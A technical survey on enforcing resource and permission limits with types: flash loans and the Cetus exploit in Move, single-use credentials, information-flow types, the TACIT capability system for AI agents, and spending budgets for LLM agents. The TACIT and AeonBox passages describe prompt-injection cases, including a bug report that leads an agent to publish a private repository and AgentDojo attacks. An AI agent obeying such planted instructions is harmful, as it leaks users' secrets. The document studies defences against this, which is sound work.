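A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower repays within the same transaction. On Ethereum, the lender's contract typically sends the money, calls the borrower's code, and then compares its balance with the balance before the loan. If money is missing, the contract reverts the transaction, which undoes the loan. The lender's programmer has to write this check correctly.

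Trail of Bits' *How Sui Move rethinks flash loan security* (2025) describes how DeepBookV3, an exchange on Sui, uses a type called FlashLoan instead. In simplified notation, its two functions are

```
borrow : amount → (Coin, FlashLoan)
repay  : (Coin, FlashLoan) → ()
```

FlashLoan is a receipt with none of Move's four abilities, so the borrower cannot copy, discard or store it. Only the module that defines it can take it apart, and only the repay function does so, so a transaction that borrows fails unless it calls repay. Move programmers call such a value a "hot potato".

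When repay runs, it compares the coin with the amount on the receipt and checks that the currency and lending pool are the right ones. The types guarantee that the amount comparison takes place, but the comparison ensures that the right amount is repaid. The Trail of Bits claim that this design needs no runtime balance checks is therefore not quite accurate.

The receipt must be linear because affine types can stop a program from performing an operation twice but can't require it to perform the operation at all. If FlashLoan had the "drop" ability, the receipt would be affine, and a borrower could discard it and keep the money, as the forum post *Sui Move Security Tip* warns. A Rust library would have the same problem, since Rust's types are affine.

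The requirement also needs a deadline, here the end of the transaction. Since no one can store the receipt, the pattern cannot enforce repayment of a loan due next month. A borrower's program could also loop forever and never reach the repay function. Linear types do not prevent this, so the blockchain must also meter execution.

### Gas

Ethereum measures computation in units of gas. Each instruction uses a certain amount, and the sender of a transaction sets a limit and pays for it in advance. Suppose the limit is 100,000 units, worth $1. If the transaction uses 60,000 units, the sender gets 40 cents back. If it needs 120,000, the blockchain stops it at 100,000 and reverts its changes, but the sender still pays the full $1. Blackshear and colleagues included a similar meter in Move, so if a borrower's program loops forever, it runs out of gas and the loan is undone along with the transaction's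 other changes.

| Mechanism | Guarantee | When it acts | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin without copy or drop | no code outside the coin module duplicates or discards a coin | before a contract's publication | rejects the contract |
| loan receipt | every completed transaction that borrows has called repay | before publication, or during the run if a user chains calls together | rejects the contract or reverts the transaction |
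| gas limit | computation costs no more than the prepaid amount | during the run | stops and reverts the transaction, and keeps the fee |

Like other runtime meters, gas works even for programs that no static analysis can bound, whereas Move's types set no numerical limit. Neither limits how much money a transaction may move, since transferring a million dollars can use as little gas as transferring one dollar.

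### The Cetus exploit

On 22 May 2025 an attacker drained the pools of Cetus, the largest exchange on Sui. BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) estimates the loss at about $223 million and calls the attack the year's largest theft from a decentralized financial service. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) puts the loss at more than $200 million, and Verichains' *Cetus Protocol $260M Exploit* puts it at $260 million.

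A Cetus pool holds two kinds of coin for traders to exchange. People who supply coins choose a price range and receive a credit called liquidity, which determines how much they can withdraw later. The attacker specified the amount of liquidity, and the contract calculated the deposit owed for it:

deposit = liquidity × (b − a) × 2⁶⁴ / (a × b)

Here a and b are the square roots of the prices at the two ends of the range. The contract stores them as large whole numbers, and the factor 2⁶⁴ keeps the result on the right scale.

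To multiply a number by 2⁶⁴, the code shifted it 64 binary places to the left, which is like appending zeros to a decimal number. Suppose a machine that can store six digits appends two zeros to 10,001. The result should be 1,000,100, but the machine keeps only the last six digits, 000,100. A safety check should therefore reject every number from 10,000 upwards. Cetus's check was equivalent to one that rejected only numbers above 990,000.

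The actual code used 256-bit numbers. The check should have rejected anything from 2¹⁹² upwards, but its threshold was 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹², so it accepted almost every number that was too large. The attacker requested about 1.04 × 10³⁴ units of liquidity in a very narrow price range, which made liquidity × (b − a) slightly larger than 2¹⁹². The shift left only a small remainder, and the contract required a deposit of one unit. With the same inputs, the correct formula gives about 3.2 × 10²⁵ units.

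Move stops a program when an addition or multiplication overflows, but Dedaub points out that a left shift silently discards the extra bits. If the programmers had multiplied by 2⁶⁴ instead of shifting, the attack would have failed with an error.

In the transaction that Dedaub analyzes, the attacker borrowed 10 million coins from Cetus in a flash swap, a variant of the flash loan. They then bought the liquidity for one unit, exchanged it for real coins, repaid the swap and kept about 5.7 million SUI, Sui's own currency. No step violated the type rules, because the program never copied or lost a coin and the attacker repaid the loan. But the contract recorded liquidity as a number and miscalculated the amount owed for it. Representing liquidity as a linear value would not have helped, because the contract would have stored the same wrong number in that value.

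According to Dedaub, the firm OtterSec had found a similar fault in the Aptos version of the code in early 2023 and recommended a shift with a safety check. The faulty check entered the code when Cetus adapted it for Sui, and two audits of that version missed it. *CetusProtocol* (Lee and Hwang, 2025), the security firm Zellic's audit of the exchange six weeks before the attack, reported only three informational findings. Zellic later told Rekt, the news site that published *Cetus*, that the arithmetic library was outside the scope of its audit. Verichains' *Multiple Sui Projects Previously Exposed to Critical Math Bug* names three other projects with the same fault, all of which had fixed it by the time of the post.

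About $60 million left Sui before anyone could stop it. MoveJay (2025), in *Inside The $223M Cetus Exploit*, reports that the operators of Sui's machines froze the remaining $162 million by blocking the attacker's addresses. Operators representing 90.9% of the voting stake then approved a plan to recover the frozen coins. Rules about who owns a coin therefore hold only as long as the operators agree to apply them.

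### The Move Prover

The fault was in arithmetic, which a different kind of tool, the Move Prover, can check. A programmer writes a specification of what a function should do. *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (2025) explains that the tool translates the specification and the code into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. If the solver finds an input for which the code violates the specification, the tool traces the failure back to the source code. Unlike a test, a successful proof covers all possible inputs.

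The specification for the faulty check could be a single sentence stating that whenever the function reports no overflow, its result equals the input times 2⁶⁴. The function violates this for the input 2¹⁹², where it returns zero and reports no overflow. Zellic's *Formal Verification* proposes the same kind of specification for an addition function in another exchange's library. An ordinary test with the input 2¹⁹² would also have exposed the fault.

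The post-mortems by Dedaub, BlockSec and MoveJay do not mention anyone running a prover on this function, so we can reasonably guess, but not be sure, that the tool would have handled the 256-bit shift. A person also has to write the specification, and if they had copied the wrong threshold from the code, the proof would have succeeded. A proof about the exchange that assumed its arithmetic library was correct would also have missed the fault, as the April audit did.

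Proofs on this scale are feasible when a team plans for them. *Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover* (Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2021) reports that the prover can check all the Move code of Diem (formerly Libra) in a few minutes. Changes to Diem's framework had to pass this check before developers could integrate them. *Formal verification in Solidity and Move* (Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini, 2025) notes that Move's designers had verification in mind from the start, while quirks of Solidity, Ethereum's main contract language, can make verification hard in practice.

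Checking a broader property, that a deposit never earns a credit worth more than the deposit itself, might have caught the error at Cetus even if no one had suspected the shift. Certora (2026), a verification firm, describes proving similar properties for Suilend, a lending service on Sui, and finding that two successive roundings gave depositors slightly more shares than they had paid for. This is the same type of fault as the one at Cetus, though the amounts were tiny.

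### Faults that remain

There is little systematic evidence on how many faults Move prevents. *MoveScanner* (2025) reports that the type system eliminates 65% of traditional contract vulnerabilities, including double spending, but that 19.3% of contracts still have security problems. These percentages are shares of different things, vulnerabilities and contracts, so they cannot be combined into an overall reduction in risk. The 19.3% figure also depends on what the scanning tool can detect. The remaining problems include resources that a contract takes in and never releases, and misconfigured modules.

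Arithmetic errors also persist. Move Maverick's *Low Findings*, a collection of audit results, lists another fault in the library that Cetus used. A function that should let very large sums wrap around to small ones stops the program instead. Auditors reported the fault in August 2025 and rated it low severity.

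## Access rights: single-use credentials and tracked capabilities

Unlike a payment, which reduces a balance, opening a door leaves the permission to open it intact. An owner can limit access by restricting how many times someone uses a permission, which permissions they can combine, or where the information they obtain may go. A limit on the number of uses is the closest to a spending cap, and linear logic suits it well.

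### Permissions as assumptions in a proof

In some access-control systems, a person who wants to open a file or a door must supply a proof that the owner's policy allows it. The assumptions of the proof are credentials, which are digitally signed statements such as "Alice says that Bob may open her office". The computer controlling access checks the signatures and the proof. In ordinary logic, Bob could use Alice's credential as often as he liked.

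In 2006, Garg, Bauer and colleagues, in *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*, separated reusable assumptions from single-use ones. Their judgements have the form

Γ ; Δ ⟹ A

which means that A follows from the assumptions in Γ, each used any number of times, and those in Δ, each used exactly once. A personal check for $10 belongs in Δ, because it states that its writer will pay the recipient $10, and the recipient may cash it only once. The logic also distinguishes "Alice says A" from A itself. If Alice signs a statement that she may read a file, it does not follow that she may.

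One of their examples is a university's course registration. Suppose Alice may take 12 more credits this semester, and a logic course worth 4 credits has 30 seats left. In simplified notation, the registration rule is

credits(Alice, 12) ⊗ seats(Logic, 30) ⊗ slot(Alice, Monday 9:00) ⊸ registered(Alice, Logic) ⊗ credits(Alice, 8) ⊗ seats(Logic, 29)

The rule uses up the three certificates on the left and issues those on the right. The certificate for 12 credits is then gone, just as the old record of "$100 remaining" must be discarded after a payment. Garg and colleagues prove that no sequence of registrations can take a student over the credit limit.

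The system must apply the whole rule in a single step. If it used up the seat and credit certificates before finding that Alice was busy on Monday at nine, nobody could join the course any more, and Alice could not register for anything else.

### Recording each use

A proof checker can ensure that a single proof does not use a credential too often, but it cannot detect uses in proofs that other machines are checking. Bob could send copies of a single-use credential to two doors. Someone has to keep one authoritative record of the credential's uses, as with a budget sent to another machine.

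In *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (2007), Bowers, Bauer and colleagues have a server called a ratifier count the uses of each limited credential, which names its ratifier. The ratifier records a use after the search for a proof has found a complete one and before the door's computer checks it. The search tries many combinations of credentials, and most of them fail, so counting every attempt would soon use up the credentials on failed attempts. If a use counted only when the door's computer checked the proof, nobody could tell beforehand whether the proof was still valid.

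In their example, Alice is out of town and lets Bob into her office once to borrow a book. Suppose instead that her credential is valid three times, and that Bob has already used it once. His next visit goes as follows:

1. Bob's phone asks the door's computer to open the door. The computer replies with the statement he must prove, "Alice says: open the office, request 8041". The number is different for every request.
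2. Bob signs "open the office, request 8041". His phone combines this with Alice's credential to make a proof.
3. The phone sends the proof to the ratifier, which checks it and finds that it uses the credential once. Two uses remain, so the ratifier reduces the count to one and signs a receipt. The receipt names the credential, the proof and the statement with the number 8041.
4. The phone sends everything to the door's computer. The computer checks the signatures and adds Alice's credential to Δ only because the receipt matches this proof. It then checks the proof and unlocks the door.

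If Bob tries to reuse the receipt, the door's computer will require a proof about request 8042, which the receipt does not mention. If he has one use left and sends proofs to two doors at once, the ratifier approves only one.

Some proofs need several limited credentials with different ratifiers. To buy a cinema ticket, a customer might use up both money and a seat, and the customer should not lose the money if someone else has just taken the last seat. The ratifiers therefore run a contract-signing protocol, in which either all of them sign or none does. Bowers and colleagues implemented a protocol in which the number of messages grows with the cube of the number of ratifiers, but they expect a typical proof to need no more than two limited credentials.

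A central database is simpler when one organization controls all the resources. In *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning describe a file system that checks all the single-use certificates in a proof and marks them as used in one database transaction. Looking up a file's basic details took 2.6 milliseconds with no single-use certificates, 156 with one and 279 with a hundred, so most of the delay comes from writing to the database at all. The system marks a certificate as used before it grants access. If it crashes between the two steps, the user can lose a permitted use but never gain an extra one. An administrator can restore the lost use.

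### Why permissions do not add up like money

Single-use credentials can also prevent some harmful combinations of access. A consultant who has worked with one company's files should not then open a competitor's. Bowers and colleagues enforce this by ensuring that opening the first company's files uses up the consultant's credential for the competitor's. But someone has to identify the conflict in advance, and many conflicts depend on what a person does with the information.

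Suppose an agent has permission to read a private customer list and to post messages on a public website. Posting first and reading afterwards is harmless, but if the agent reads first, its post may contain the list. Payments of $10 and $20 total $30 in either order, whereas the risk from these two actions depends on their order and on the content of the post. Limiting the agent to one read and one post does not prevent the leak, since one of each is enough. Limiting the permissions it holds at any one time does not prevent it either, because the agent could give up its permission to read before receiving permission to post and still have the list.

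Human approval of each step is a weak safeguard too. Fonseca's *AeonBox* cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 97% of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but a user who sees one command at a time can easily miss a leak that requires two commands.

Fonseca proposes a type system that tracks the sequence of operations. An agent using GitHub must pass a value called a session to each operation. Reading a private repository returns a session marked as tainted, and creating a public post requires an untainted one. Sessions are linear, so a program cannot reuse the session it had before reading the private data.

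In Fonseca's example, a user asks for the most urgent bug report, and the newest report contains an instruction to publish the contents of the largest private repository. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in text that an agent will read. The agent obeys and writes a program that reads the repository and posts its contents, but the checker rejects the program because the private read taints the session before the post. AeonBox is a proposal without systematic tests. It is also rather strict, because one private read rules out every later public post in the same session, even posts unrelated to the private data.

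### Security levels as grades

A more precise method gives each piece of data a security level and lets a program send data only to places with the same level or a higher one. The aim is noninterference, which *Wanilla* (2025) divides into confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that an attacker cannot learn secrets from a system's public outputs, and integrity means that an attacker cannot alter its trusted data by changing untrusted inputs.

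*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) uses four levels, each combining "public" or "secret" with "trusted" or "untrusted". Suppose an agent writes one summary of both a secret report by a trusted colleague and a public web page by a stranger. The summary is secret and untrusted, so the agent should neither publish it nor use it to decide a payment. Its level is the join of the two sources' levels, which is the lowest level at least as high as both. A lattice is a set of levels in which any two have a join and a meet (the highest level no higher than either).

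A join behaves differently from a sum. Two secret reports together are still secret, and adding a hundred public pages does not change that.

Security levels form a semiring, so graded types can track them. Liepelt and colleagues give the version with two levels, called public and private here. A variable's grade is the most private level its data can have without making the program unsafe. The next table compares these grades with counts.

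| Use of the variable | Count | Security grade |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | private |
| one ordinary use | 1 | public |
| two ordinary uses | 1 + 1 = 2 | public |
| one use in a public result, one in a private result | 1 + 1 = 2 | public |

An unused variable may hold anything, so its grade is "private". When a program uses a variable in two places, the stricter requirement applies, so addition is the meet of the two grades. Multiplication is the join. Putting an ordinary use inside a private package raises its grade from public to private, because nobody without access to the package can see the result.

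In the customer list example, a program that posts a summary of the list gives the list the grade "public". The list is private, so the checker rejects the program, but it accepts one that stores the same summary in a private package. Noninterference here means that a function can take private data and return a public result, but the result cannot depend on the data. Liepelt and colleagues credit proofs of this to earlier work, including some of their own.

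*Graded Modal Types for Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) reports that, at least in the Granule language, reversing the order of the levels is an unsatisfactory way to get integrity when one system has to enforce both integrity and confidentiality. Its solution is a separate kind of package for trusted data, with rules that let information flow from trusted to public to private. The paper compares the relationship between the two kinds of package to that between uniqueness and linearity.

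### TACIT: checking the programs that agents write

A different approach is to track what a piece of code can reach. Capture checking, an experimental feature of the programming language Scala 3, lists the capabilities that a value may use in the value's type. For example, a function that takes some text and writes it to a file f has the type

String ->{f} Unit

where Unit means that the function returns no useful result. The braces contain the capture set. It may include a capability that the function never uses, but it cannot omit one that the function does use. A function with an empty capture set is pure, so it cannot write to a file or send a message.

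*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents in a system called TACIT. The agent submits short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly. The compiler checks each program, which runs only if it passes. A program can reach files, the network and other software only through TACIT's library. The compiler also forbids features that could hide a capability from the type checker, such as unchecked conversions between types.

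The design assumes that the agent's language model may act on an attacker's behalf. The trusted components are the compiler, the library, the system that runs the code and, optionally, a second language model on the user's computer.

A program obtains a permission for the length of one block of code. Each of these two blocks requests access to the folder "/data":

```
val text = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
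  fs.access("notes.txt").read()

val later = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()          // error
```

The first block reads a file and returns its text. The second tries to return a function that would read the file after the permission had expired. That function's type includes fs in its capture set, but fs is not defined outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. The earlier withBudget function kept budgets from escaping in a similar way. Unlike a budget, fs is not linear, so a program can use it any number of times before the block ends.

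The text from the first block remains available after the permission expires, so a later block with network access could send it to someone. For sensitive files, TACIT therefore returns the text in a wrapper called Classified. The agent's program can process the contents only by passing a function to the wrapper's map operation, which accepts only pure functions and wraps the result again. A function that writes the text to a file f is not pure, because its capture set contains f. A pure function also cannot request access to a folder while it runs, because the request itself requires a capability.

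If the program prints a classified value, the agent receives only the text "Classified(\*\*\*\*)", while the user sees the contents on a separate channel. The agent can still do useful work with classified data. To summarize a secret contract, its program passes the wrapped text to the trusted local model, which returns a wrapped summary. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can write a program that calculates the length, but only the user sees the answer.

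### Results

Odersky and colleagues first tested whether agents leaked secrets from a sample software project, which contained passwords for online services, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to have authority to see them. They ran the resulting 131 trials on each model once with the Classified wrapper and once without it.

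| Model | No leak, with wrapper | No leak, without wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 (100%) | 129 (98.5%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 (100%) | 120 (91.6%) |

Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious tasks but in only 3 of the 120 trials with injections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injection but failed two of the malicious tasks. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks, and a test with more malicious users would have shown a larger gap.

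The perfect scores are what the type system should produce, so they mainly show that the implementation works as intended. Denying the agent access to the secret folder would also have stopped the leaks, but some of the ordinary tasks required it to work with secrets, such as summarizing a confidential incident report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Claude's lower score without the wrapper is partly an artifact of their setup, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

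They also ran AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection, with two other models. Of 1,926 attacks, the benchmark counted one as successful. In that attack, the user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the requested hotel's reviews. The agent booked the correct hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the recommendation. TACIT's rules permit this because the reviews are public and the user may read them.

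CaMeL, a system that tracks the origin of data while a program runs, also let through one attack on the same benchmark, according to its developers' figures. The two systems' success rates on ordinary tasks differ widely for some models and types of task, though Odersky and colleagues describe the rates as comparable. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

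Agents performed about as well writing Scala as they did calling tools directly. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without, a difference of five bugs. In the customer service tests, at most 8% of an agent's programs failed to compile at first, and the agents usually corrected these within one or two tries.

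### What TACIT does not cover

An agent can still leak information through timing, as in the attack on private databases described earlier. The compiler also has no control over programs outside Scala, so if the agent may run external commands, the only remaining protection is the list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend combining TACIT with a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that a process can use.

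Some library code uses forbidden features internally, and its programmers must verify that this is safe. The basic theory of capture checking has machine-checked soundness proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say a further argument is needed to show that the restricted version of Scala gives the guarantees they describe. The type system also does not check whether a permitted action is sensible, so an agent with permission to cancel reservations can cancel the wrong one.

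### Adding counts

Capture sets record which capabilities a program can reach, but not how often it uses them. If "call" is a capability for a paid service, a function that uses it once and a function that uses it 6,000 times can both have the type

Query ->{call} Answer

Capture sets combine by union, and the union of {call} with {call} is {call}, so like security levels and unlike costs, they don't count repeated uses. An agent with a capability to make $10 payments could therefore make forty such payments, and the type checker would accept every program it submitted.

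To limit the number of uses, the type would have to attach a grade to each capability, such as {call: 2}, and function types would need grades like those in graded type systems. Types could still record security levels by using a pair of grades, one for the level and one for the count.

The checker would also need to detect when two names refer to the same capability; otherwise, each name could have its own allowance of calls. *System Capybara* (2026) extends capture checking with rules for keeping capabilities separate, which could help, but these rules alone do not count uses. Alternatively, each use could consume a linear token. Spiwack and colleagues propose a Haskell extension that works this way for memory, where a program needs a linear capability to read or write a location.

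Even with these changes, a type would limit only the program the compiler is checking, so the number of remaining calls has to carry over from one of the agent's programs to the next. Block-by-block permissions also create a new capability for each request. If every capability allowed six calls, an agent could make twelve by opening two blocks. This is the minting problem again, and the solution is for trusted code to keep one count for all the blocks.

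TACIT's library would be a suitable place for that count, since every call has to go through it. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding rate limits there but leave this to future work. The library would then reject the seventh call at run time, and the type system would ensure that no program could bypass the library to reach the service.

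## Experiments with spending budgets for AI agents

Trusted code that counts every call, as suggested for TACIT's library, can also keep a budget in dollars. This is harder for calls to a language model because their exact price isn't known in advance. Suppliers charge for each token (a word or piece of a word) in both the prompt, which is the text a program sends, and the model's output. A program can measure its prompt before a call, but the length of the output is unknown until the model finishes.

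### The catalogue of overruns

Khan's 63 confirmed incidents come from public bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Khan selected 21 agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars and either a budget setting or a bug report about excessive cost. Khan then searched the projects' reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidates and kept 110. Those 110 are the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

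Retry loops account for 27 of the 110 entries, the largest group. In another 11, a parent agent handed work to several sub-agents. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days. In one case, a program pasted a single image into a prompt as text, making the prompt about 254,000 tokens long.

A second person labeled the reports independently and mostly agreed with the first labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.837. The two people sorted reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments and feature requests, but they did not score the label "confirmed incident", so the count of 63 depends on Khan's own grouping. For the causes of the overruns, kappa was only 0.44.

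The sample does not show how common overruns are. It also cannot be used to rank the projects, because popular projects attract more bug reports. Khan found no case of an overrun being stopped before a user had paid, but people rarely file bug reports about overruns that did not happen. In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without searching for cost problems, 12 had similar reports. This supports the claim that the problem recurs, though only one person read those reports.

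### Spend, split and merge

Khan's Rust library stores a budget as a whole number of units worth $0.00001 each, which Khan calls micro-cents. Suppose a budget holds 100 units and a program hands 40 of them to a sub-agent before making a call of its own. In simplified notation:

```
(mine, theirs)   = split(budget, 40)      -- 60 and 40
(mine2, receipt) = spend(mine, 31)        -- 29 left, 31 reserved
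refund           = confirm(receipt, 23)   -- the call cost 23, so 8 come back
mine3            = merge(mine2, refund)   -- 37
```

The 37 units in mine3, the sub-agent's 40 and the 23 spent add up to 100. Each operation takes ownership of the budgets it receives, so Rust's ownership rules prevent the program from spending from "budget" or "mine" again. Khan wrote nine small programs that broke the library's rules, for example by copying a budget, and the compiler rejected all nine.

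The types only prevent copying and reuse. The spend operation enforces the cap at runtime by rejecting any call whose reservation exceeds the remaining units.

### Three sub-agents with one budget

Khan tested the library on the check-then-spend race, running each of five versions 30 times. In each trial, three sub-agents started at the same time, and each tried to make one call to the model Claude Haiku 4.5. A call cost 23 micro-cents in four of the five versions. The versions that reserved money before a call set aside 31 micro-cents, 16 for the prompt and 15 for the longest output the program allowed. The table gives amounts in micro-cents.

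| Version | Cap | Calls made per trial | Spent per trial | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, affine budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, affine budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The last version used a much shorter prompt, so its call cost only 1 micro-cent.

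Without a lock, all three sub-agents read a balance of 60 and made their calls, because none recorded its cost until the model had answered. With a lock, the first sub-agent reserved 31, leaving 29, which was not enough for a second reservation. If a second sub-agent had waited for the first call to finish, the balance would have been 37, enough for its own call.

With a cap of 60 micro-cents, the affine version gave each of the three sub-agents 20, less than the 31 a call required, so it stayed within the cap by making no calls. With a cap of 100, each sub-agent had 33 and all three made their calls. But they spent only 69, so the Python version without a lock would also have stayed within that cap. The affine budget did not allow some calls and refuse others in either test.

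The types prevent this mistake with Budget values. Khan translated the faulty Python program into Rust in three ways: giving one budget to two sub-agents, copying it, and using the parent budget after a split. None of these versions compiled. In Python, if a programmer forgets the lock, the program still runs and overspends.

The 30 repetitions add very little evidence because Khan set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Each trial therefore sent the same prompts, received nearly the same answers and ran the sub-agents in the same order. A significance test that treats the trials as independent gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷, but Khan does not rely on it because the trials are nearly identical. The experiment shows how the race happens and how it can be prevented, but does not estimate how often real agents overspend. The failure of the version without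 a lock also depends on the chosen cap, since three calls at 23 micro-cents each fit within any cap of 69 or more.

In a separate test, Khan made 160 runs at temperatures from 0 to 1, and none exceeded its cap. If the runs were independent, this result is compatible with a true overspending rate of up to about 2%.

### One agent needs only a counter

Khan also ran a single agent that kept retrying a failing task, with a cap of 2 cents. Five setups built from existing tools exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while the Rust library never did. Three of the five setups limited the number of steps, which does not limit the cost of each step. The other two tracked cost but checked it only after each call.

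A four-line Python counter matched the Rust library, with no overspending in 30 runs. It used the same cost estimates and also checked the budget before each call. For a single agent, checking before each call explains the result, and the types add nothing. The types become useful when several parts of a program share a budget and a programmer could forget to coordinate them.

### How much to reserve

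A check before the call works only if the reservation is at least as large as the bill. The library reserves enough for the longest output the program allows. It estimates the number of tokens in the prompt from its length in bytes, because a token normally takes up at least one byte. But a provider may add text to the prompt, such as descriptions of the tools a model can use. Khan found prompts to Anthropic's models for which the token count was up to 1.88 times the byte count, so the library doubles the byte count.

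These precautions make most reservations much too large. Across 5,190 calls, the default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. An adaptive method lowered the median to 2.1. Using a supplier's own token counter brought the ratio close to 1, but added about one to two seconds per call.

Large reservations can stop an agent early. Khan added the library to Rig, an existing Rust framework for agents, and gave an agent 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. A call cost about 0.18 cents on average but had to reserve about 1 cent, more than the 0.96 cents left. At the average price, that money would have paid for about five more tasks.

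Reasoning models can make a reservation too small because they produce hidden tokens before they answer, and suppliers bill for those tokens. Suppose a program reserves 0.75 cents for up to 500 tokens of output at $15 per million. Khan reports that hidden tokens can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible ones, which here would cost between 3.75 and 37.5 cents. If the supplier's output limit does not cover hidden tokens, the bill can exceed the reservation many times over, and Khan's bound no longer holds. Some suppliers offer a separate limit on reasoning tokens. With a limit of 1,024 at the same price, the program could restore the bound by reserving about 1.5 cents more.

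Refunds also make the budget depend on the supplier reporting costs accurately. Suppose a program reserves 30 cents for a call that costs 20, but the supplier reports a cost of 10. The program then returns 20 cents to the budget instead of 10. Khan's catalogue includes four cases in which the reported usage was missing or wrong. In a simulation of 1,000 sessions in which the supplier reported half the true usage, 666 exceeded the cap. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. Comparing the budget with the true bill after every three calls reduced these figures to 593 sessions and 23%. A program that never gives refunds avoids the problem, but runs out of budget much sooner.

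### Fewer rounds or a smaller budget?

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) tracks resources with a monitor that runs alongside the agent, rather than with types. A contract sets limits on resources such as tokens, calls and time, and defines conditions for success. The monitor adds up the agent's use after each action and stops the agent once it reaches a limit. The agent also receives messages about its remaining budget.

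In the paper's largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems, and another tested the code and asked for revisions. The pair attempted each problem once with a contract and once without.

| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | none | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds | 6 | 3 |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 42 (60.0%) | 37 (52.9%) |

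Token use fell by 90%. The difference in success rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop of several percentage points. Even so, the average number of tokens per solved problem fell from about 58,000 to 6,500.

The saving does not show that a token cap works. Ye and Tan report a variance of 10.1 million for the runs with a contract. A single run that reached the 50,000-token limit would have made the variance much larger, so none of the 70 runs can have reached it. The saving must have come from other differences between the conditions. The contract halved the maximum number of rounds, limited the agents to six model calls and gave them repeated updates on their usage. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes.

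Another of their experiments suggests that a tight time limit can lower a model's success rate. A model solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86% with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit. However, 26% of attempts ran out of time in the first condition, compared with 10% in the second. If those attempts were counted as failures, the model solved about 95% of the puzzles it finished in each condition, so the time limit accounts for nearly the whole difference.

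### Zero violations and 56,000 tokens

Ye and Tan also report "zero conservation violations" in 50 trials in which three agents researched a topic together. In one of those trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000.

The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The zero means that the budgets the parent agent handed out never added up to more than its own budget of 100,000 tokens, while the 56,000 is what an agent actually used. Three agents given 40,000, 30,000 and 30,000 tokens could each exceed their share by 40% and use 140,000 tokens in total without violating the rule on allocations. Ye and Tan state the law in terms of consumption, so the zero confirms only part of it.

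The paper presents the case as a success for the monitor, which halted the agent, but the agent had already exceeded its budget by 16,000 tokens. The paper acknowledges that this happened because the monitor counts a call's tokens only after the call has finished.

A monitor of this kind can still enforce a strict cap if each call has a maximum size. Suppose no call can use more than 16,000 tokens. If the monitor allows a new call only while the total is below 24,000, the agent stays below 40,000. Reserving the maximum before each call has the same effect, and also works when several calls run at once. When Khan tested the contracts with a check before each call and a cap of 2 cents, they never exceeded the cap, and neither did the Rust library or a locked Python counter.

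### Calls with an unknown outcome

Reservations raise the question of what to do when a program crashes, or a reply gets lost, in the middle of a call. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system for running long-lived agents that records each reservation in a database before it sends the request. The record therefore survives a crash. Afterwards, the system settles the reservation according to what it can establish. For a reservation of 8,000 tokens, the possible outcomes are:

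| What the system can establish | Charged | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| the call finished and used 5,000 tokens | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| the call never started | 0 | 8,000 |
| the call may have started, and its use is unknown | 8,000 | 0 |

The system counts what an agent uses against its own budget and the budget of every agent above it. A parent with 100,000 tokens can therefore give three sub-agents limits of 40,000 each, because the parent's budget still limits their combined use to 100,000. Splitting the budget among them would have required smaller limits.

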